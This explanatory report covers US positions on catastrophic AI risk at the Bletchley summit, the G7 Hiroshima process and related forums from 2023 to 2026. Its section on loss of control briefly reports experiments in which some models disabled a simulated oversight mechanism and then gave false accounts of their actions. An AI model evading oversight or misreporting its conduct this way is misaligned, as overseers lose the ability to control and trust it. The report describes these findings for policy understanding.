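# United States positions on catastrophic AI risk in international forums, 2023–2026

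## What counts as catastrophic AI risk, and where does the United States take positions on it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes or enables very large-scale harm, for example through biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, nuclear use or loss of human control. Governments held their first summit on the subject in 2023, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has been central to the diplomacy since. Under President Joe Biden, US officials helped write international texts warning of such harm. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, and his administration has told the United Nations that it rejects "global governance" of AI, by which US officials mean international bodies or rules that would control how countries develop and use the technology. In autumn 2026, the Trump administration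 opened a dialogue with China on dangerous AI incidents.

Those facts look contradictory only if a government that refuses international rules must also think the danger unreal. It need not.

### Which dangers count

Most of the diplomacy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code and answering scientific questions. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments agreed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrower systems that could do comparable harm. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind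 it in 2026, and a government that signs a text on frontier AI is also taking a view on systems that nobody has built yet.

The Bletchley Declaration says AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse a model or if a model departs from what people intended.

Weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case of misuse. In May 2024 ministers at the second summit, in Seoul, said that a model could pose "severe risks" if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). This test is fairly narrow because it covers terrorists and other private groups, not states with their own laboratories. It would presumably also exclude a model that only repeats textbook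 content, though the ministers did not say how much help counts as meaningful. Companies have struggled with the same threshold. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that the Bletchley summit set in motion, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They find it hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still protects the public.

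An AI-assisted cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk when it could bring down something millions of people depend on, such as a power grid or a payment system. Most AI-assisted crime still falls short of that. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

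The worry about nuclear use differs from both because it concerns weapons that states already have. The fear is that an AI system would decide to fire them, or would distort the warnings and advice that leaders rely on to make that decision. Bengio and colleagues do not give the subject a separate chapter. Diplomats have taken it up partly through US talks with China about human control over military decisions.

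Loss of control is the danger that experts dispute most. It means an AI system acting against human intent, or evading human oversight, in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues argue that three conditions would have to hold together:

- The system must have the necessary abilities, among them carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is under test, and copying itself to new machines.
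- It must have a tendency to use them against its overseers, either because someone directs it to or because training left it with goals that its developers did not intend.
- People must have placed it where it can do damage, with access to important infrastructure and permission to act.

Laboratory work gives some support to the first two. In one experiment, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, having learned a different goal from the one they intended. Neither result comes close to a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but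 their evidence was published before December 2025, so the judgement does not cover the models of 2026. Some of the experts they cite find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire those abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The Seoul ministers set a lower threshold, under which a model's capability or propensity to evade oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission, could pose a severe risk whether or not people could later regain control. In a looser sense, loss of control can also mean that people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that their control weakens without any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control. An official who mentions "human control" without further detail may mean any of these.

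Bias, invasions of privacy and job loss fall outside the category. The Bletchley governments covered bias, fairness and privacy in a separate passage and called them "critically important", so the separation does not mean they matter less. Bengio and colleagues class effects on employment as a systemic risk, one that comes from the wide use of AI across the economy. Job losses could be so large that someone might fairly call them catastrophic, but they would come from systems that do what their owners want, and the remedies (retraining, taxes, unemployment insurance) have little in common with testing a model for its knowledge of pathogens. Disinformation is a borderline case because the Bletchley governments listed it as something that frontier AI may amplify, next to their concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

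### The forums and their procedures

No single body handles these dangers. The United States discusses AI with other governments in at least seven settings, and each setting's procedures affect how much weight its texts deserve.

| Forum | Who sits in it | How a text comes about | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments that the host invites; the list changes each time | The host negotiates a declaration and each government decides whether to join | No |
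| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the European Union (EU) | All members must agree | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | All members must agree; otherwise the host can issue a statement alone | No |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states, with one vote each | By consensus or by majority vote | No; resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations |
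| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) | Nine votes, and no veto from a permanent member | Its decisions do; speeches and debates do not |
| Networks of technical agencies | AI safety institutes and similar government bodies that test advanced models | Agencies agree on joint statements and shared testing | No |
| Leaders' meetings with China | The two presidents and their delegations | The two sides may agree on a text, or each may publish its own account | Normally a political promise only |

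The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies, also works by consensus and without legal force.

Only the Security Council can impose a duty on countries that did not agree to it, and the United States holds a veto there. Other forums usually produce non-binding declarations, which state shared views or intentions but create no legal duty. No forum in the table can therefore impose a new legal obligation on AI on the United States against its will. American objections to global governance concern precedent, political pressure and what such bodies might become.

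Adoption by consensus means that members approve a text without a vote because none formally objects, though some may have little enthusiasm for it. In the G20, it also lets any member block a text, as two meetings in the United States showed in the autumn of 2026. In early September, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a statement about innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called consensus in the group "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Eight weeks later, G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta and did not reach consensus. The United States instead issued a chair's statement, which the host writes alone and which does not commit other members, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom. The Secretary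 of State, Marco Rubio, blamed the presence of countries at war with one another, so the failure is not evidence of disagreement over AI.

The United States and China may describe the same meeting differently. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a broader and vaguer statement from Xi that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. It is safest to treat as agreed only what both governments report.

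### How a government takes a position

Sponsoring a text is the strongest ordinary way to support it, because the sponsor drafts the wording and works to win others over. The United States did this in the General Assembly in 2024 with a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. Signing a text, or letting the host add the country's name to a list, is also deliberate, but someone else may have written the wording. A government may join a consensus only because it did not think objecting was worth the trouble.

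A vote against a measure is publicly recorded, and diplomats often give their reasons in a speech afterward. When a government declines to sign a text, as the United States did at the Paris summit in February 2025, the text itself doesn't record the refusal, and outsiders have to work out the reasons from speeches and interviews. Governments also signal their position through whom they send, since a vice president gives a meeting more importance than a junior delegation does. A country can also issue a written statement without joining anything.

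The United States still signs international texts on AI. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains with nine partners, including India, Japan, the UK and the United Arab Emirates, as Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an initiative led by the State Department, and covers access to the technology and infrastructure that AI needs. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups. So when the United States refuses to sign another text, it is making a choice about that text or that forum, and further evidence is needed to show which.

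### Who speaks for the United States

The president's statements carry the most weight. Vice presidents have led the US delegations at AI summits, with Kamala Harris at Bletchley Park for Biden and JD Vance in Paris for Trump. The State Department runs most negotiations. The Commerce Department matters for technical work because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy now speaks regularly abroad. Its director, Michael Kratsios, addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, a day after Trump spoke to the General Assembly. The Treasury often speaks first on AI and China, perhaps because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also handles the trade talks.

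Because there are so many speakers, the weight of a statement depends on the speaker's rank and the setting. A prepared speech at the UN is better evidence of policy than a remark on television. Statements from before and after 20 January 2025 come from different administrations, even when the department and subject are the same.

Official American vocabulary can also mislead. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more able than any human, but the order's term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. American references to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China therefore mean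 a dialogue about AI.

### Accepting a risk and accepting rules

Each text raises two separate questions: whether the United States, by joining or refusing it, accepted that the danger exists, and whether it accepted international rules about that danger.

At Bletchley Park, the participating governments explicitly acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophe, but they promised to build "respective risk-based policies" and noted that their approaches might differ. The Seoul ministers likewise spoke of frameworks for managing risk in their own jurisdictions. Biden's officials could endorse both texts without giving any foreign body authority over an American company.

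The Trump administration's conduct in autumn 2026 gives further reason to separate whether the United States sees serious AI risks from whether it supports new rules to address them. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that a White House official expected Washington to press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Later that month, Trump agreed with Xi on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent said the dialogue with China should help in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper also recalled that Trump, when he agreed to the channel, had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Officials who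 want such a channel evidently think serious AI incidents are possible. "Guardrails", however, can mean domestic law as well as international rules, and a president may oppose either without opposing the other.

"Rules" also needs a definition, since almost any cooperation involves some agreed practice. Governments can exchange information about incidents, compare test methods, settle on a shared danger threshold, create a body to oversee developers, or write a treaty. The first two leave each country free to build what it likes. A shared threshold starts to limit that freedom if governments promise to act when a model crosses it, and an oversight body or a treaty may limit it much more. It makes sense to count an arrangement as an international rule if it would restrict what a country may develop or use, or give outsiders authority over those decisions. By that test, the warning channel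 with China is cooperation on risk, and the bodies that Washington opposed in the G20 are closer to rules.

Silence about catastrophic risk is the hardest thing to interpret. The G20 statement from Chapel Hill has six themes, including pro-innovation policy, intellectual property and supply chains, but safety is not one of them. A meeting about innovation might leave out catastrophic risk under any president, so one such omission is weak evidence that a government doubts the danger. It would be stronger evidence if American negotiators had asked to remove the subject.

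## What did the United States agree to at Bletchley Park in 2023?

The United States agreed to two texts at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023, it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU and 27 other countries, including China. The next day, it joined the EU, nine other countries and the leading AI companies in a smaller session that ended in a statement on testing new models. Neither text is binding, but two days before the summit opened, Biden had signed an executive order that put legal duties on American companies, and his officials drew on it for much of what they said in Britain.

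### The passage on frontier AI

The governments devoted a paragraph of the Declaration to frontier AI. In it, they named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of danger. Alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what its developers and users want.

The phrase "issues of control" is milder than "loss of control". It could include a problem that engineers quickly notice and fix, so a government could agree to it without believing that any AI system will ever permanently escape human control. Still, the signatories applied their warning of catastrophic harm to accidents as well as attacks.

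In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States and the other signatories attributed the dangers of misuse and loss of control partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they called a better understanding of the risks and possible responses "especially urgent." The declaration does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, or estimate how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen. It also does not mention human extinction, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of before the summit.

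According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". This goes a little further than the Declaration, but Britain issued the summary as chair, so it is weaker evidence of the American view.

### What the agenda asked of governments

The first part of the signatories' two-part agenda was to identify the risks that concern them all, build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and update it as capabilities grow. In line with this, the countries at the summit backed the survey that became the International AI Safety Report.

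The other part is about policy. Each country would make its own and collaborate with the others "as appropriate". Governments would also develop their own tests, risk measures and expertise, and press companies that develop frontier models to be more open.

A country could keep these promises by funding some research and writing whatever safety policy it chose. The governments set no deadline, created no new body and named no level of danger that would require action. They said companies building frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities.

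The signatories also said that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Biden's officials accepted this wording in the same paragraph in which the signatories said that many AI risks are best addressed through international cooperation. So although "pro-innovation" sounds like the Trump administration's vocabulary, and G20 ministers agreed on a pro-innovation theme in Chapel Hill in 2026, the word's appearance in a later American text is not much evidence that the United States changed its mind about the danger.

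### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. Its official text is the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Besides catastrophic risk, the order covers discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for the most dangerous systems. These are large, general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

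The examples in that definition match the concerns of the Declaration closely, though they are more specific:

| | Bletchley Declaration | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Special concern about biotechnology | Making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Special concern about cybersecurity | Automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets |
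| Control | Unintended issues of control | Evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation |
| Companies | Governments encourage openness | Companies must report to the federal government |

The definition also covers models that companies release with safeguards in place. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained in its annotated copy of the order (CNAS 2023) that companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with access to a model can often undo that with a few hundred dollars' worth of further training.

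Biden used the Defense Production Act to seek the reports, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to require companies to disclose their training plans, how they protected models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because even a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous.

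Even before official testing guidance was issued, companies had to report any results on whether a model could help private groups acquire biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The US government was therefore asking about self-replication, a major loss-of-control concern, about half a year before ministers in Seoul included it in an international text.

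The reporting section required companies to inform the government but gave the Commerce Department no power to stop them from releasing a model. So even at home, the Biden administration's rules did not go as far as its acknowledgment of the danger.

Biden also committed his administration to promoting safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors", which is consistent with its signing the Bletchley Declaration alongside China two days later. But he was wary of those competitors, and in the same order he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train powerful models.

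A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Trump rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, from 2026, are similar to those in the rescinded order. The UK government's page on the Declaration, last updated in February 2025, still lists the United States, but the list records who was represented in 2023 and is little evidence of what the new administration thinks of the text.

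### Harris's speech in London

On the summit's opening day Harris spoke at the American embassy in London, about 50 miles from Bletchley Park.

In the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris begins with the catastrophic risks, warning of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She says people call these threats existential because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She calls them profound and says they demand global action.

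She then applied the word "existential" to other harms. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him, and a democracy in which people cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

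"Existential" usually refers to harms that threaten humanity's survival, but Harris used it to describe how completely a harm upends one person's life or one institution. A man's wrongful imprisonment is a grave injustice, but it is not a catastrophic AI risk. Harris did not set the two kinds of harm against each other, and it would be wrong to read her speech as doubting the danger to humanity. The speech probably made catastrophe one of a longer list of American concerns about AI.

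Her examples of threats to humanity were both cases of misuse. She did not discuss AI systems that escape human control, although Biden had listed that danger in the order.

Vice President Kamala Harris went further than the Declaration on international rules. She said that the United States would work with its allies and partners to apply existing international rules to AI and to "create new rules and norms", and she cited a declaration on military AI that the United States was asking other countries to join. She called the companies' voluntary commitments only an initial step and said that, without strong government oversight, some firms put profit before public safety. She also wanted American domestic policy to be "a model for global policy". She therefore had in mind international norms that began in Washington, and she did not propose any body that could overrule the US government.

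Harris attended the summit on 2 November. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, recorded that on arrival she answered a shouted question by saying the summit would make a difference, and ignored another about whether AI would "exterminate us". According to the White House briefing in those reports, she planned to use the leaders' session to press for action on discriminatory algorithms and on telling authentic government content from AI fakes. Afterwards, she told reporters that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks (American Presidency Project, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, 2023).

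### Raimondo and the AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at Bletchley Park on the first day and kept closer to the summit's subject. Her prepared text, the US Department of Commerce's *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), lists misuse and the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend" as two dangers of the most advanced AI. The Declaration pairs almost exactly the same dangers.

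Raimondo also compared AI with nuclear weapons. She said superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age to set up "global mechanisms of assurance", and that AI was more complex because it involved every country and the private sector. She looked forward to "policy alignment across the globe". This was about as far toward international rules as American officials went at Bletchley, though she did not say what the mechanisms for AI would be. The Chinese vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for collaboration from the same stage, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a University of Southampton commentary.

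Harris's main announcement, made in London the same day, was the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Biden's order had already told NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests, and the new institute would help with that work. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would focus on evaluating the most advanced models, help develop standards for testing them and provide places for researchers to test them.

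Regulators elsewhere in government would use the institute's technical guidance, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), but the institute would not be a regulator itself. The guidance would cover subjects including algorithmic discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content, so the institute's remit reflected the full spectrum of AI risks that Harris had described.

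Raimondo promised a formal partnership with the safety institute that Sunak had announced the week before. The two governments signed a memorandum in April 2024. In the US Department of Commerce's *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called the memorandum the culmination of that promise.

### The session on testing models

On 2 November Sunak gathered a smaller group to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU as participants. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

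The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and not only by their developers. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders carry out such tests. They planned to invest in their own testing expertise, work toward shared methods and, where it was safe, share results with countries where a model would be in use.

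Each government took on this role for models that companies develop within its borders and under its laws. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government was mainly responsible for them. Countries where people use the models kept whatever powers they had to protect their citizens but gained no new authority over American companies.

British ministers described the result in stronger terms than the statement supports. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they reported a joint agreement for frontier models "to be tested for safety both before and after they are rolled out". In the statement, governments "plan" to act, depending on their circumstances. It does not specify any test, any standard that a model must meet, or what should happen if a model does badly.

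The chair's summary records that some participants wanted to go further. They suggested that governments put the voluntary commitments into law, require developers to prove some models safe before release, and test models early in training. Participants left these ideas for the next summits. The summary does not attribute the suggestions to anyone, so it is not evidence of whether the American delegation supported or opposed them.

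The United States and China accepted the same description of the danger at Bletchley, but only the United States joined the testing plan. China's delegate, Wu, seems to have been present on the second day. Britain left him off that day's list of participants and he did not appear in the group photograph, but the Chinese science ministry then said that he had attended the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The ministry would not explain why China had not backed the plan, and the British government would not discuss who had attended. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of "like-minded countries".

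### Praise, criticism and the charge that Washington upstaged its host

Sunak called the Declaration a landmark, and even unfriendly coverage credited him with getting China and the United States to agree on one text. He told reporters that people had been wrong to say that Britain should not invite China, or that it would never get an agreement. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* counted the testing plan and the permanent British institute among the results.

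Critics found the texts thin. Chan and Lawless wrote in *UK's Sunak discusses AI risks with Kamala Harris at summit*, for the Associated Press, that leaders had agreed on the importance of containing the risks "if not the details". *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, in the trade publication ITPro, criticized the lack of steps toward regulation. The Declaration did lack them, but it is unclear whether a stronger text was available, since Congress had passed no general law on AI and Biden's officials could hardly promise one on its behalf. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and a participant, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

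Another complaint was that Sunak had picked the wrong dangers. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt of Politico described Harris's speech as a "gentle rebuke" to a summit that concentrated on risks that had not yet materialised (article available in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK*, 2024). Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, called the distinction between short-term and long-term risks "overblown". He said companies were already training models, some of them 50 times more powerful than existing ones, so the risks at the frontier were near-term too.

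Sunak and the White House differed in emphasis before the summit, but ITPro Today exaggerated the difference when it contrasted Sunak's "doomsday scenarios" with a White House that cared about tangible problems. Biden had just ordered companies to report whether their models could help make biological weapons or copy themselves, which Sunak had not done.

Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit, Raimondo announced an American AI safety institute a week after Sunak had announced what he called the world's first, and Harris gave her speech away from Bletchley Park on opening day. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023). He thought the timing was insensitive because Sunak was trying to show that Britain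 led the field.

Both governments rejected the charge. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plans for an institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. Sunak called the American institute a very welcome development. When Politico asked him whether the executive order had upstaged him, he answered "actually the opposite" and said he was pleased that Washington had used the occasion.

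If the British official was right, Washington did not ambush its host. That does not answer Menon's complaint about leadership, and the Americans were fairly open about wanting to lead. Harris's aides told Politico that she meant to present the American approach to AI as the blueprint for every country, including the UK.

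## What has the United States supported in the G7's work on AI?

The United States has kept joining G7 texts on AI under both Biden and Trump, even after it began to refuse texts elsewhere. The most detailed is a code of conduct from October 2023, which covers weapons and self-copying models. It closely follows promises that Biden's officials had already obtained from American companies. The warnings about weapons disappeared from the G7's main AI statements in 2025, but ministers brought some of them back in 2026, with Trump in office.

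### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

G7 leaders created the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of negotiations on guardrails for advanced AI, at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October they announced eleven Guiding Principles and a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers, according to National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles and code of conduct*. Biden signed his executive order on AI the same day.

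The principles are brief, and the Code explains how developers should apply them. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments ask companies to test their systems at several stages, particularly before release, and to pay attention to a list of risks "as appropriate". The most serious are:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if a system makes it easier to develop, acquire or use them, including for private groups.
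- Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The governments add that these abilities also have defensive uses, so a developer might be right to include them.
- Models that copy themselves or train other models.
- Systems that can control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
- Chain reactions, in which one event harms up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

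The same list includes bias, privacy and disinformation. The Code is more specific about weapons than the Bletchley Declaration, but its language is milder. It does not use the word "catastrophic" or mention models that deceive people or evade oversight, both of which Biden had included in his order.

Testing is one of eleven actions for developers. They should also watch for misuse after release, publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and adopt risk-management policies. They should protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The remaining actions concern labelling AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

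The Code comes closest to a prohibition where it tells organizations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The governments did not define "substantial" or assign anyone to decide when a system posed such risks. They also accepted that each jurisdiction could carry out the Code in its own way. Biden's officials could therefore support it as easily as they had supported the Bletchley texts.

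On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider framework that includes the Code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa, calls the framework the first policy package of its kind from the group's democratic leaders. Governments outside the G7 backed the Code at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### What Washington had already obtained from companies

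On 21 July 2023 Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers including biosecurity and cybersecurity. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that testers would also check whether a model lowered the barriers to weapons development or could copy itself. The American commitments therefore included the gravest items on the Code's list three months before the Code did.

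Each of the eight commitments also has a counterpart among the Code's eleven actions, and some of the wording is almost the same. Under both texts, companies are to help with the "greatest challenges" of the day and guard against insiders who might leak unreleased model weights. The G7 governments added risk-management policies, international technical standards and the protection of data and intellectual property. Inflection, one of the seven companies, said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code built on the White House commitments.

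This is good evidence that the United States shaped the Code, though not of who wrote which line. It also means that following the Code added fairly little for a company that had made the July commitments.

Biden's officials wanted to take their approach abroad. They had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments and said they wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima Process. They promised to work with allies on "a strong international framework to govern the development and use of AI".

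Officials used both the July 2023 White House commitments and the G7 Code to fill a gap until governments made firmer rules. The July commitments last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The G7 governments asked companies to follow the Code while the governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Neither arrangement has a penalty for companies that don't comply.

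### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 governments promised in the Code to propose ways of monitoring whether companies followed it. Their digital ministers took this up in the March 2024 Trento Declaration, and the group turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) describes the task as monitoring "voluntary application" by organizations, which means a company can avoid the monitoring by not taking part.

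The OECD tested a reporting framework with 20 organizations in ten countries and launched it on 7 February 2025. The work dated from the Biden administration, and Trump had been president for less than three weeks, so the launch is weak evidence of the new administration's views.

Organizations describe how they assess risks, handle security vulnerabilities, govern their most advanced systems and share information about incidents. The OECD calls the format standardised in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. But Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, that the answers varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. Without comparable answers, a reader cannot tell whether one company tests for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons more thoroughly than another.

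The OECD's first announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, listed 19 organizations. The large American companies among them were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Amazon was not listed, although it had pledged to take part. Meta, xAI and Inflection were also missing, although Inflection supported the Code. The first round eventually produced 25 reports.

Nobody appears to check the answers companies submit. The OECD publishes them and says that listing a company is not an endorsement or certification, according to *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, an article by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In its analysis of the first round, the OECD (2025) concluded that many organizations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial (red-team)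 testing. The analysis relied on companies' own reports, so it is better evidence of what developers claim than of how safe their models are. The OECD has since opened a revised version of the reporting system to a wider range of organizations, and it planned to use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

### Apulia and Kananaskis

At their June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders said in the preamble to their communiqué that they were cooperating to "harness the benefits and manage the risks" of AI. They promised a "brand" for organizations that implement the Code. They also agreed that the AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would work more closely together, according to Digital Watch's *G7 Italy summit unveils AI action plan*.

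The communiqué does not record what each delegation asked for. The Biden administration was already pursuing cooperation between institutes with Britain, so this was probably among the American aims. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration including measures regarding artificial intelligence* reports that the leaders also wanted their countries' approaches to AI governance to be interoperable. Interoperable rules can differ as long as they work together, so this goal, too, left the United States free to write its own laws.

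Trump was president when the G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. Their main text on AI, the *Leaders’ Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), is about helping small firms and public services adopt AI and finding enough energy to run it. The leaders discussed strain on electricity grids, challenges for labour markets and the danger that poorer countries would miss out. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models or any other loss of control.

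The G7's standard adjectives for AI also changed. In 2023 its governments wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In Kananaskis they wanted AI that was "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" and that "mitigates negative externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on third parties. The term technically covers a pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen, but few readers would think the leaders meant that. The older phrase survives in the name of a 2024 action plan on AI at work, which the G7 leaders cited.

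The purpose of the Hiroshima process also changed. The leaders now planned to use its results to build trust among small businesses and their customers. G7 industry and digital ministers did much the same in Montréal that December. In a section called "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", they valued the OECD reporting framework for "facilitating user trust" (G7, 2025), and they did not mention severe risks either.

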